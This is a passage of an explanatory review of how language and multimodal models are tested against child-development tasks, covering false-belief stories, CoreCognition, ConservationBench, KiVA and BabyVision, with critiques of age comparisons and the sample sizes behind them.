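| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
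| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks it is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John about the move | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy answers, so its mark of 99 percent would be misleading. The answers also depended on irrelevant details. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 answered correctly when the question was worded differently, but an extra space in the story made it answer incorrectly.

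Kosinski replies that a few examples from two tasks can't show how often a model fails, and that a model can fail for reasons other than not understanding belief. For example, a model that doesn't understand transparency will fail the transparent-bag story however well it understands belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) give this reply some support in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

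This explanation doesn't fit the stories in which Sam wrote the label herself or Mark moved the cat. There, GPT-3.5 seems to have followed the pattern of the classic task. The score of GPT-3-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that Ullman tested, also fell sharply on Kosinski's own controls, which supports this interpretation. Ullman was probably right about GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 passed most of the controls, including those in which someone tells the character the truth.

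GPT-3.5 also made the opposite mistake from three-year-olds, who fail to recognize when a character has a false belief. Its answers gave characters false beliefs they would not have. In seven of the eight altered stories, the right answer is what is really in the bag or where the cat really is, so a child who always answers with the facts would get those seven right and still fail the Maxi task. A good test therefore needs both the original and the altered stories.

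### What newer models do

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of the eight patterns, with two questions for each. They mostly tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows total marks, with half a mark for an answer that was nearly right or that the model later corrected.

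| Model | Moved object in a clear container or on top of something (4 questions) | The other five patterns (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0 | 7 |

The reasoning models got most of the other questions right, including those about a transparent container with a misleading label. But they all did badly when the moved object was in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

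De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the room to realise that Adu will see the flower on entering. Claude's remark fits the simpler explanation that it mistook the story for the familiar one. Some people might also give Claude's answer, since Adu might head for the chest before noticing the suitcase, but the study has no human answers to compare.

De Haan and colleagues also present another team's results for slightly older models on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories about moved objects. These results show why tests still need true-belief questions. As OpenAI's o3-mini did more reasoning, its score on false-belief questions rose from 63 to 91 to almost 100 percent, but its score on true-belief questions fell from 66 to 39 to 29 percent, so its average stayed at about 64 percent. The extra reasoning mainly made the model more likely to say that the character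 was mistaken. This didn't happen with o1, whose true-belief score rose from 37 to 49 percent with more reasoning.

All five newer models in the table got full marks on the basic version of the standard stories, and all but Grok-3-mini did on a harder version about what one character believes another believes. A perfect score can't be converted into an age, because children of many ages also get everything right.

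### Other languages

Most of this research is in English. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese, built from three English benchmarks. These contain stories about moved objects, conversations in which some people miss part of what is said, and negotiations. GPT-4o translated the material, three annotators per language corrected it, and the team replaced English names with labels such as "Person 1". The test has 15,115 questions, about 3,000 per language. A language model also translated the questions in Multi-ToM, a 2024 benchmark, but the team behind it checked many of them by translating them back with Google Translate.

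A model may fail in Japanese because it reads Japanese poorly or because it reasons poorly about beliefs. To separate these causes, Chan and colleagues also asked factual questions about the same conversations. The models did well on these in all five languages, but all except DeepSeek R1 did much worse on questions about beliefs, so poor reading can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because finding a stated fact is easier than working out who heard what. A closer control would require the same steps but no reasoning about anyone's beliefs. For example, psychologists have asked children where an object appears in a photograph taken before someone moved it.

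Scores on the belief questions varied by language, but not in the same way for every model. On the conversations, DeepSeek R1 scored 84 percent in Chinese and 76 in English. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher in Japanese than in Chinese, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 59 percent in English and 42 in Japanese. Qwen 2.5 72B scored around 45 percent in all five languages. Differences in training data are a more likely cause than a harder Chinese translation, which should have lowered R1's score too.

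Chan and colleagues also trained two small models on one language at a time. In some cases, training in a language other than the test language helped most. For instance, French training gave the best results in English, and English training gave the best results in Japanese. This suggests that part of what the models lacked was skill at the task, not knowledge of the language.

### Children in other countries

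*Theory of Mind Development in Chinese Children* (Liu, Wellman and colleagues, 2008) combines studies of more than 3,000 children in mainland China and Hong Kong with studies from the United States and Canada. In all four places, children's answers went from mostly wrong to mostly right along similar curves, but at different ages. Canadian children began to score above chance at about 38 months and Hong Kong children at about 64 months. Mainland Chinese and American children began at similar ages between those two. Liu and colleagues considered siblings, bilingualism and social class, among other things, but found no simple explanation for the differences.

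Differences this large make an age equivalent depend on the country. A score typical of Canadian four-year-olds would be typical of six-year-olds in Hong Kong. Liu and colleagues estimate that the odds of a right answer are 13 times higher in Canada than in Hong Kong for children of the same age. If 75 percent of Canadian children of some age answer correctly, about 19 percent of Hong Kong children of that age should. Kosinski's "six-year-old" comes from pooled studies in several countries.

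Translation can change children's scores as well. The English verb "think" doesn't indicate whether a belief is true, but Mandarin has both a neutral verb and *yǐwéi*, which implies that the belief is false. Liu and colleagues found that verbs like *yǐwéi* roughly doubled the odds of a right answer, enough to raise a score of 50 percent to 66 percent. Anyone translating belief questions into Mandarin for models has to choose between the two verbs, and *yǐwéi* could give away the answer.

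### From puppets to text

Wellman and colleagues found that children did equally well whether Maxi was a puppet, a drawing, a person on video or a real person. A language model gets only a written description, so this finding may not apply to it.

Text makes the task easier in some ways. A child has to notice and remember that Maxi is out of the room, whereas Kosinski's story states that Sam "doesn't open the bag and doesn't look inside", and the model can reread it. Wellman and colleagues found that children's odds of a right answer almost doubled when the experimenter made the character's state of mind more obvious. But text also makes some things harder. A reader has to infer from the word "glass" that a cat in a glass box is visible, which a child would simply see.

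A multimodal test would be closer to what children do. MMToM-QA is a multimodal benchmark about a person's beliefs and goals at home, but the results that de Haan and colleagues report come from its text-only part. OpenAI's o1 got 94 to 96 percent of the belief questions right and 57 to 60 percent of those about goals. These scores don't show whether a model could tell from a video what the person had seen. (LEVANTE-bench also has a theory-of-mind task.)

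### Same answers or same reasoning

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "having" a theory of mind. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation. Most of the positive evidence concerns the answers, while most of the negative evidence, such as Ullman's altered stories, is meant to test the computation.

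Their example is the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows her a mirror. If she touches her own forehead, she has probably recognised herself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but this wouldn't make the test a bad one for children, who aren't programmed that way.

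The claim that a model reasons like a six-year-old treats evidence about its answers as evidence about its reasoning. Kosinski leaves open whether GPT-4 has a theory of mind and, following Alan Turing, argues that whether it has one or only acts as if it does makes little practical difference. This is reasonable for situations similar to the ones tested. But two methods that give the same answer about Maxi can give different answers about a glass box, so the method matters for predicting what a model will do in a new situation.

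The models' answers don't fully match children's either. Chan and colleagues found that most models did better on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks than on questions about what one person thinks. Children usually learn to answer the simpler kind first.

Altered stories can rule out particular shortcuts, but they can't show that a model uses the same computation as people. Hu and colleagues add that such stories may test general reasoning more than theory of mind. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing what researchers who study animals do: rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

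Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, which found that a language model's internal activity carries information about whether a character's belief is true or false. This finding is suggestive, but a network can contain information it doesn't use. A stronger test would be to alter that activity and see whether the model's answer about the character changes.

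## CoreCognition: testing models for what infants and young children know

Most children can pass false-belief tests by about age five. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) created CoreCognition, a benchmark of 12 abilities that range from what infants know about objects to abilities they assign to teenagers. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, they found that multimodal models do well on the late abilities and badly on the early ones. They conclude that models lack the basic knowledge that human reasoning depends on.

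The tested models had large gaps in what they could work out from pictures. But there is only weak evidence that these gaps follow the order of child development, and even less that they undermine other abilities.

### Core knowledge and Piaget's stages

The idea of core knowledge, which comes mainly from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, is that infants have a few specialised systems for representing objects, actions, numbers, space and other people, and that later learning builds on these. A standard example is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them.

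Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look. In one classic experiment, a screen swings up and hides a box. Babies look longer if the screen seems to pass through the place where the box was than if it stops against the box, which suggests they expected the box to still be there. Experiments using this method indicate that infants represent hidden objects from about three and a half months, according to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

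Jean Piaget's older theory held that infants acquire object permanence gradually, by acting on things. In one test in this tradition, an experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches. Younger infants often still search at A. Searching also requires the baby to plan a movement and suppress a habit, so the test may understate what the baby knows.

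Piaget divided childhood into four stages. The sensorimotor stage lasts until about age two, and the preoperational stage until about seven. In the concrete operational stage, children can reason systematically about physical things, for instance by imagining a change in reverse. In the formal operational stage, which begins at 11 or 12, they can reason abstractly.

Conservation of liquid marks the start of the concrete operational stage. The experimenter pours water from a tall glass into a short, wide one and asks whether the amount is still the same. *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which children under five to seven generally fail and children older than seven or eight tend to pass. Children usually grasp conservation of number and length before conservation of volume.

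### Twelve abilities in order of age

CoreCognition sorts the abilities it tests by Piaget's stages, but leaves out the preoperational stage because it treats that stage as a transition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for two OpenAI models.

| Stage | Ability | Example | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary | Where one object ends and the next begins | 86 | 87 | 79 |
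| | Continuity | A train visible at both ends of a tunnel is one train | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| | Permanence | A ball under a cup still exists | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| | Spatiality | Where objects are relative to one another | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| | Perceptual constancy | A ball doesn't shrink as it flies away | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | Unsupported objects fall | 92 | 59 | 75 |
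| | Perspective-taking | What someone sees from the other side | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| | Conservation | Pouring doesn't change the amount | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| | Hierarchical relations | All roses are flowers, but not the reverse | 72 | 58 | 75 |
| Formal operational | Intentions | Why someone reaches for a cup | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| | Mechanical reasoning | How a mechanism will behave | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| | Tool use | Which object will do a job | 92 | 97 | 98 |

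For each ability, the team devised five to ten basic scenarios, such as a ball hidden under one of several cups that are then shuffled, and made many versions of each. This produced 1,503 true/false and multiple-choice questions, more than 95 per ability, about single images, sets of images or videos. Every question appears several times with the options in a different order, and the score is the share of right answers.

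Li and colleagues tested about 230 models with 11 prompts each, then dropped 12 models because too many of their replies matched none of the answer options. Most prompts, including one that offered a $200 tip, made little difference to accuracy. Adding a short description of the concept being tested raised accuracy by more than 6 percent, so some failures may come from misinterpreting what a question is about.

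The human scores seem to come from 20 people recruited online, and no children took the test. Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions harder than those psychologists give children, reasoning that the models know as much as well-educated adults. GPT-4o's score of 53 percent on permanence therefore doesn't mean it failed something a four-month-old can do. The baby only has to look longer at a screen, whereas the model has to follow cups through a series of images and name the right one. Adults got 12 percent of these questions wrong.

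### How good is the evidence for an early–late gap?

Li and colleagues found that models did significantly better on the three formal operational abilities than on those of either earlier stage. GPT-4o averaged 87 percent on these three, the same as people, but only 65 percent on the other nine, where people averaged 85 percent.

However, scores don't rise steadily with the age at which children develop the abilities. GPT-4o averages 71 percent on the sensorimotor abilities, which develop in infancy, and 57 percent on the concrete operational ones, which develop during the school years. The finding depends on models doing well on three particular abilities, and on those three belonging at the end of childhood.

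Two of the late abilities, understanding intentions and using tools, probably belong at an earlier stage. Li and colleagues date a full understanding of intentions to about age 12, but one of the sources they cite, the false-belief review by Wellman and colleagues, found children clearly above chance by age four. Another study they cite found that ten-month-olds inferred how much someone valued a goal from the effort put into reaching it. Knowledge of other people is one of Spelke's core systems, so on her theory intentions belong with the early abilities. Tool use also starts early, since toddlers eat with spoons. If both were moved to an earlier stage, the late abilities on which GPT-4o does best would count as early ones.

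A simpler explanation is that the questions differ in how much they depend on fine visual detail. A model that recognises a hammer and a nail can answer a question about tools using its training text, but that text doesn't help it work out which cup the ball is under. Li and colleagues found the gap separately in single images, sets of images and videos, so video alone can't be the cause. The questions within each format could still differ in how much visual detail they require.

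Seven of the 30 models in the paper's detailed results show the opposite pattern. InternVL3-78B, for example, scored 74 percent on perspective-taking and 35 percent on intentions, while most models outside this group scored around 30 and 75 percent, respectively. A split this sharp may well come from a difference in how the team ran or scored the two groups.

The trend with model size is similar to the overall pattern. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line relating accuracy to the number of parameters for each ability. Accuracy rose significantly less with size for seven of the nine earlier-developing abilities than for the late ones; the exceptions were hierarchical relations and perceptual constancy. Accuracy on perspective-taking fell as models got larger. The team suspects that larger models more often answer from the camera's viewpoint, a mistake Piaget also saw in young children,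 but doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were of this kind.

A newer model has since nearly closed the overall gap with people. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, retested CoreCognition using scores adjusted for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 78.5 when adjusted for guessing, compared with 79.1 for people and 73.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People's unadjusted accuracy was 87 percent, which implies that guessing alone would get about 38 percent of answers right. At that chance level, GPT-5's unadjusted accuracy would also be about 87 percent.

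GPT-5's total score limits how far it can trail people on the early abilities. If the three late abilities make up a quarter of the questions, even a perfect score on them would leave GPT-5 with about 82 percent on the other nine, only about 3 points below people. GPT-4o was 20 points below. GPT-5 may still lag on individual abilities. Across eight spatial benchmarks, Cai and colleagues found that the best models remained well behind people at perspective-taking. Some of the gain could also come from contamination, since the questions were public before GPT-5's release.

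### Concept Hacking

Ullman altered false-belief stories to catch models that were repeating a familiar answer. Li and colleagues did much the same with pictures, using a method they call Concept Hacking. They paired 45 of their questions with altered versions that keep the wording and the general look of the scene but change the relevant fact, so the right answer is reversed.

One pair tests perceptual constancy. The ordinary image shows a bridge of uniform width running out to sea, and the question is whether the bridge really gets narrower. The altered image keeps the viewing angle and the surroundings, but now the bridge does taper. Four kinds of test taker would do as follows:

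| Test taker | Uniform bridge | Tapering bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the bridge's real shape | Right | Right |
| Always assumes that narrowing is an illusion | Right | Wrong |
| Takes the picture at face value | Wrong | Right |
| Guesses between two answers | Right half the time | Right half the time |

A guesser gets both questions in a pair right a quarter of the time, so you can't identify a guesser from a single pair. Over 45 such pairs, a guesser would get both right in about 11, a test taker who understood the concept in nearly all, and one who relied on the shortcut in almost none.

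GPT-4o used the shortcut on the bridge question. Its answer for the tapering version was that the converging lines "create an illusion of decreasing width". Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary questions overall but scored below chance on the altered ones. Others showed the opposite pattern. Most models scored above chance on both kinds of question but below people, and larger models were not reliably better.

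A model that answers wrongly about the altered bridge may still have perceptual constancy. People assume regular shapes too, which is why an Ames room looks rectangular through a peephole even though its walls slant. People did well on both halves of Concept Hacking, so the altered images must contain enough clues for them. A model might still miss those clues because its image encoder blurs them.

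The paper reports accuracy on each half separately, so readers can't tell exactly how often a model gets both halves of a pair right. A model that is right 70 percent of the time on each half could get both right in 40 to 70 percent of pairs.

### Conservation when the amount really changes

Results on conservation show how much the pairs matter. In a 2024 study, Luo and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Li's, gave five models 365 tasks based on Piaget's. GPT-4o got 97 percent right when it saw a change, such as water being poured or a row of coins being spread out, but only 31 percent when it had to compare two rows or two lengths in a single picture. Luo and colleagues' interpretation, reflected in the paper's title, is that models know the law of conservation without understanding more and less.

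The mistakes were also unlike children's. Young children tend to think that a longer row contains more coins. Whenever GPT-4o got one of the 95 number questions wrong, it answered as if the shorter, more tightly packed row had more.

But in the tasks where something changed, the amount always stayed the same, so a model could score 100 percent by answering "the same" every time. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed this with ConservationBench. It has 192 videos in which the amount stays the same and 192 matching ones in which someone changes it by adding a coin, leaving some of the water in the first glass or keeping back some of the dough. Each question has three options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for four of the 112 models.

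| | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 44 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 45 | 37 |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96 | 2 | 2 |

One model with about a billion parameters answers "the same" almost regardless of what happens, as its results on the changed videos show. On the unchanged videos alone, it beats GPT-5, and its score looks like that of a child who has fully mastered conservation. Across all 112 models, those that did better on one kind of video tended to do worse on the other (correlation −0.51).

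Luo and colleagues traced much of this habit to the wording of the questions. When they replaced the frames with blank white images, 62 models still answered "the same" roughly 70 to 85 percent of the time. The models gave that answer only about 60 percent of the time when shown the real frames of the unchanged videos, where it was correct, so the pictures made them less accurate.

The paper sets the chance level for pairs too high, at 33 percent, which makes the models look worse than they should. Only three models exceed that level. Someone guessing independently among three options gets both answers right one time in nine, or 11 percent, and 27 models do better than that. The best model is still 56 points behind the human score, which comes from only six people.

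It is less clear that the missing ability is conservation. A model has to count coins or compare rows to notice that a row has gained a coin, which GPT-4o did badly even in a single picture. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the liquid levels in the first and last frames, judged them about equal and missed what the unfinished pouring implied. A child who miscounted would also fail this test, even if they knew that spreading coins out doesn't create new ones.

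Neither more frames nor a definition of conservation in the prompt reliably helped. Larger models did a little better on the changed videos, where size explained 24 percent of the variance in accuracy, but hardly any better on the unchanged ones. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### KiVA: the same puzzles for children and models

CoreCognition and ConservationBench have no scores from children. KiVA does. In *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), each puzzle shows an everyday object before and after a change in its colour, size, number, rotation or reflection. The test taker answers up to three questions:

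1. What kind of change was it? (For example, a change in number.)
2. How exactly did it change? (One object was added.) This question comes only after a right answer to the first.
3. Which of three pictures shows a new object changing in the same way?

Guessing is right 25 percent of the time on the first question and 33 percent on the others. The basic set has 1,400 changes, and a harder set for adults has 2,900. The team tested GPT-4V, o1, two open models, 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five, who did ten puzzles each.

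On the first question, three of the four models beat the children at recognising changes in colour and rotation. The models did worse on each later question, while the children could usually describe a change and apply it to a new object. On the last question, o1, the best model, did worse than the children on number and reflection. Telling models the right rule beforehand didn't solve the problem, so they had trouble both finding a rule and applying it.

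Yiu and colleagues conclude that the models can't match a three-year-old on number and reflection. But the children's average age was just over four, and 42 children are too few to show much about each year of age separately. The format of the test also affected the results. o1 did better on colour, size and number when the pictures came as separate images instead of one composite. Without the first two questions, children did worse on the third, while o1 improved on reflection and declined on rotation.

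KiVA also provides evidence against a general early–late reversal. The better models did best on colour and size, which infants handle earlier than rotation, reflection and number, according to Yiu and colleagues. o1 also made more mistakes on the kinds of change that children found harder and that took adults longer.

### Does failing an early ability mean lacking a foundation?

Even a solid gap between early and later abilities would show that models lack a foundation only if later abilities depend on earlier ones in children and the same dependence holds in machines. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument from BabyVision, their set of visual puzzles.

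The order in which children acquire abilities doesn't establish that later ones depend on earlier ones. Nearly all children walk before they read, but a child who can't walk can still learn to read. In some cases, psychologists have better reasons to infer dependence. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) explains that the developmental psychologist Susan Carey holds that people construct new concepts by combining and enriching core systems. Some dependencies are close to logical, since nobody can follow a ball under a moving cup without assuming that the ball still exists. It is much less obvious that using a tool depends on conservation.

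Li and colleagues used correlations among models' scores to look for signs that later abilities depend on earlier ones. Permanence, spatiality and continuity correlated only weakly with most later abilities, which they take as a sign that models lack the supporting structure that children have. This could also mean that models can do the later tasks without the earlier abilities. Yet they also report that most of the 12 abilities strongly predict scores on 26 public benchmarks, and they take this as a sign that core abilities matter for higher ones. As with M3GIA, it could simply mean that better models do better on everything.

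GPT-4o scored 97 percent on tool use but 53 percent on permanence, which suggests that it can answer most of the tool questions without tracking hidden objects. Li and colleagues suspect that such success comes from matching familiar patterns and would fail in unfamiliar situations. They could test this with questions that require both abilities, such as a video in which the only suitable tool disappears behind a box and the model must then say how to do the job. A model that left the hidden tool out of its answer would be failing at tool use because it lacked permanence.

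The CoreCognition paper accepts that a machine might reach general intelligence by a route unlike a child's. It argues that core knowledge may still reflect principles that any intelligent agent needs, because it also appears in other animals. But unlike a model trained mostly on text, other animals share much of their evolutionary history with people and also have to find food and avoid obstacles.

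Psychologists also disagree about how much adult thinking still depends on what infants know. Core-knowledge theorists see language as a powerful addition to older mental systems, while others think it fundamentally reorganises thought, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). If the second group is right, a system that learns from language may not need to start with what infants know.

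The most direct test would be to train a model on an early ability and see whether later ones improve. Zhang and colleagues have done the first half, training a video-generating model on 1.5 million short animations of objects that disappear from view, fall or collide. They argue that failures of object permanence and solidity could be "structurally upstream" of other failures, since a model that lets objects pass through each other can't produce a realistic collision. In blind comparisons by 20 people, their model ranked third of 14, and first of the four that work by continuing a given video.

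This suggests that training can improve these abilities, at least in the kinds of scene the model was trained on. The test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training scenes, so the result doesn't show whether the model also got better at tasks supposed to depend on permanence. ConservationBench similarly leaves open whether a model that fails at conservation is also worse at planning, using tools or controlling a robot.

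## BabyVision: visual puzzles given to models and to children aged 3 to 12

CoreCognition has no scores from children, so its claim about early abilities depends on when psychologists think children acquire them. Chen and colleagues gave some of the visual puzzles in BabyVision to both models and 80 children. In January 2026 they reported that most leading multimodal models did worse than three-year-olds, and that the best was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. They concluded that models lack visual abilities that people develop before they learn to talk.

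The models did badly on these puzzles, which adults almost always solved. But the comparison with six-year-olds rests on 20 puzzles, too few to measure a 20-point gap with any precision. Reported scores have also risen so fast since January that the problem no longer seems well described as a missing foundation.

### How the puzzles were made

Chen and colleagues drew up 22 types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The types fall into four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding three-dimensional structures and finding patterns. The team picked four or five example pictures of each type and found about 4,000 candidates by searching the web for similar ones. Annotators then wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable picture, and two experts checked that the answer followed from the picture.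 Chen and colleagues presented the final set of 388 puzzles in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

In one line-following puzzle, a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core each sit at the end of a winding line. The lines cross several times, and the test taker must follow them to say which of three coloured bins each object goes to. In the block-counting puzzles, the test taker sees a drawing of stacked cubes, some hidden behind or under others, and gives the total number.

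Only 135 of the puzzles are multiple choice. The other 253 need a short written answer, so guessing doesn't help much. The team removed pictures that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge, which should make the puzzles easier than most of M3GIA's questions to use in other languages. But as with M3GIA, material from the web may be in the models' training data. Some of the ideas came from standard tests, but the puzzles themselves are new and have no age norms.

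### The results in January

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for adults and three models on some of the puzzle types and on the whole set.

| Puzzle type | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting objects along crossing lines | 90 | 13 | 32 | 9 |
| Mazes | 95 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Finding identical figures | 80 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100 | 21 | 16 | 9 |
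| Unfolding a cube | 78 | 42 | 38 | 8 |
| Choosing the view from another side | 94 | 67 | 50 | 20 |
| Logical patterns | 100 | 68 | 68 | 19 |
| All 388 puzzles | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

Block counting was hard for every model, and Gemini's 20.5 percent was the best score. Gemini's averages for the four groups were closer together: 54 percent for patterns, 54 for telling shapes apart, 46 for three-dimensional structures and 43 for following lines. (The paper's table has the second and third of these the wrong way round, as the scores for the individual types show.)

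The models' scores varied widely even within a group. On a second kind of line puzzle, called "lines observation" by Chen and colleagues, Gemini scored 83 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 56 and Claude scored zero. But GPT-5.2 scored more than twice as high as Gemini on connecting objects along crossing lines. If following a line were one ability that a model either has or lacks, its scores on the two kinds of puzzle should be more alike.

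Larger models scored only a little higher. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 235-billion-parameter version scored 22 percent and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 15 percent.

### Two groups of people, two sets of puzzles

The adult score of 94.1 percent comes from 16 people with at least a bachelor's degree, who each did all 388 puzzles. The children did a test of 20 puzzles, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover the different categories. Twenty children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, had a single 45-minute class period for the test.

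No child took the full test, so Gemini's score of 49.7 percent on it has no age equivalent. The claim in the paper's abstract that Gemini "scores 49.7, lagging behind 6-year-old humans" combines results from two tests. The 49.7 comes from the full test, while the gap of about 20 points between Gemini and 6-year-olds comes from the short test.

Chen and colleagues warn that results may differ in other schools and cultures. The youngest children's scores may also understate what they can see. Three-year-olds can't read the questions, so presumably an adult read them aloud, and many children that age would lose interest in a series of puzzles well before 45 minutes were up.

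### How much 20 puzzles can show

Suppose a model can solve exactly half of all puzzles of this kind. On a random set of 20 it will sometimes get 8 right and sometimes 13, depending on which puzzles happen to be in the set. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of this luck, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11

or 11 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a score of 50 percent is compatible with a true ability anywhere from 28 to 72 percent. A gap of 20 points fits inside that margin. Running the model three times, as Chen and colleagues did on the full test, doesn't help, because the puzzles stay the same.

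This calculation is for one score, though, and what matters here is the difference between two. The children and the models did the same 20 puzzles. If the set happened to contain many easy ones, both would have scored higher, and the luck would partly cancel out. The standard error of the difference is

√((c² + m² − 2 × r × c × m) / n)

where n is the number of puzzles, c is how much the share of children who succeed varies from puzzle to puzzle (as a standard deviation), m is the same for the model, and r is the correlation between the two. If the children and the model had done different puzzles, the term with r would disappear.

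The paper doesn't give results for each of the 20 puzzles, so r is unknown, but invented values show how much it matters. A model tends to solve a given puzzle nearly always or nearly never, so let m be 0.5. Children of the same age differ from one another, so the share who succeed varies less from puzzle to puzzle, and c might be 0.2.

| Correlation (r) | Standard error of the difference | 95 percent margin |
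|---|---|---|
| 0.5: the model and the children find the same puzzles hard | 10 points | ±19 points |
| 0: no relation | 12 points | ±24 points |
| −0.5: the model finds the children's easy puzzles hard | 14 points | ±27 points |

A gap of 20 points is just large enough to rule out luck if the model's and the children's results on the puzzles have a correlation of 0.5, but not if they are uncorrelated. Using the same puzzles can therefore help only if the model and the children tend to struggle with the same ones. They may not, since Chen and colleagues mainly argue that models see differently from people.

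The small number of children adds less uncertainty than the small number of puzzles. If six-year-olds' scores on the short test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 20 children has a standard error of 15/√20, or 3.4 points. The team could have used more puzzles without testing any child for longer. If the 20 children at each age had each done a different set of 20 puzzles, their 400 answers would have been enough to cover all 388 puzzles once. With the values above and no correlation, this would have cut the margin due to the choice of puzzles from about 24 points to about 5.

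This uncertainty affects where the best model belongs between ages three and six, or whether it belongs in that range at all. It doesn't change the conclusion about the weakest models. Chen and colleagues describe most of them as well below the average three-year-old, and on the full test Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80 points below adults.

ChildBench has an even smaller sample of children. Its 5,346 questions cover ten tasks that resemble early-learning worksheets, such as counting objects, finding the odd one out and saying which of several overlapping shapes is on top. Liu, Wu and colleagues report in *Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (AAAI 2026) that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45 percent right and five-year-olds 96 percent. The five-year-olds' score comes from two children, who answered 100 of the questions with their parents present. A question counted as correct only if both children got it right.

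A hundred questions are enough to measure how well these two children did, but we can learn almost nothing about five-year-olds in general from two children. The score is also suspiciously high. BabyVision's graduates scored only 80 percent on finding identical figures, which is also one of ChildBench's ten tasks. ChildBench's versions may be much easier, or the parents may have done more than read out the questions.

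### Do the puzzles test what develops before language?

Chen and colleagues describe BabyVision as a test of abilities that emerge before or alongside language. They cite research showing that infants can tell shapes apart and follow moving objects within their first months. Some of that research belongs to the core-knowledge tradition that CoreCognition is based on.

The puzzles require much more than this. An infant shows that she has followed an object by looking at the place where it should reappear. To solve some BabyVision puzzles, a child has to understand a question, keep a rule in mind and check many similar figures one by one. Others require finding a route on a metro map or recognising letters and numbers, which people learn at school.

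The cube-unfolding puzzles are the clearest mismatch with what babies can do. The test taker matches a cube with the flat shape that folds into it, and 22 percent of the graduates' answers were wrong. Babies can't have mastered a skill that university graduates often get wrong. The graduates' score isn't a fluke of this test, since people average about 82 percent on *SpatialViz-Bench*'s questions about mental rotation, folding and similar tasks, according to Epoch AI's page on that benchmark.

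The children's scores also suggest that much of what the short test measures develops after language does. Gemini scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds, so the six-year-olds must have scored more than 20 points higher than the three-year-olds, who can already talk.

BabyVision is still a reasonable test of vision, because knowing many facts doesn't help with tasks such as following a line to a bin. But a low score is evidence that a model is bad at careful looking, not that it lacks something infants have.

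### Pictures turned into words

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their account, a model translates a picture into something like language before it reasons. The translation can keep "a red car on a road", but it loses whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge.

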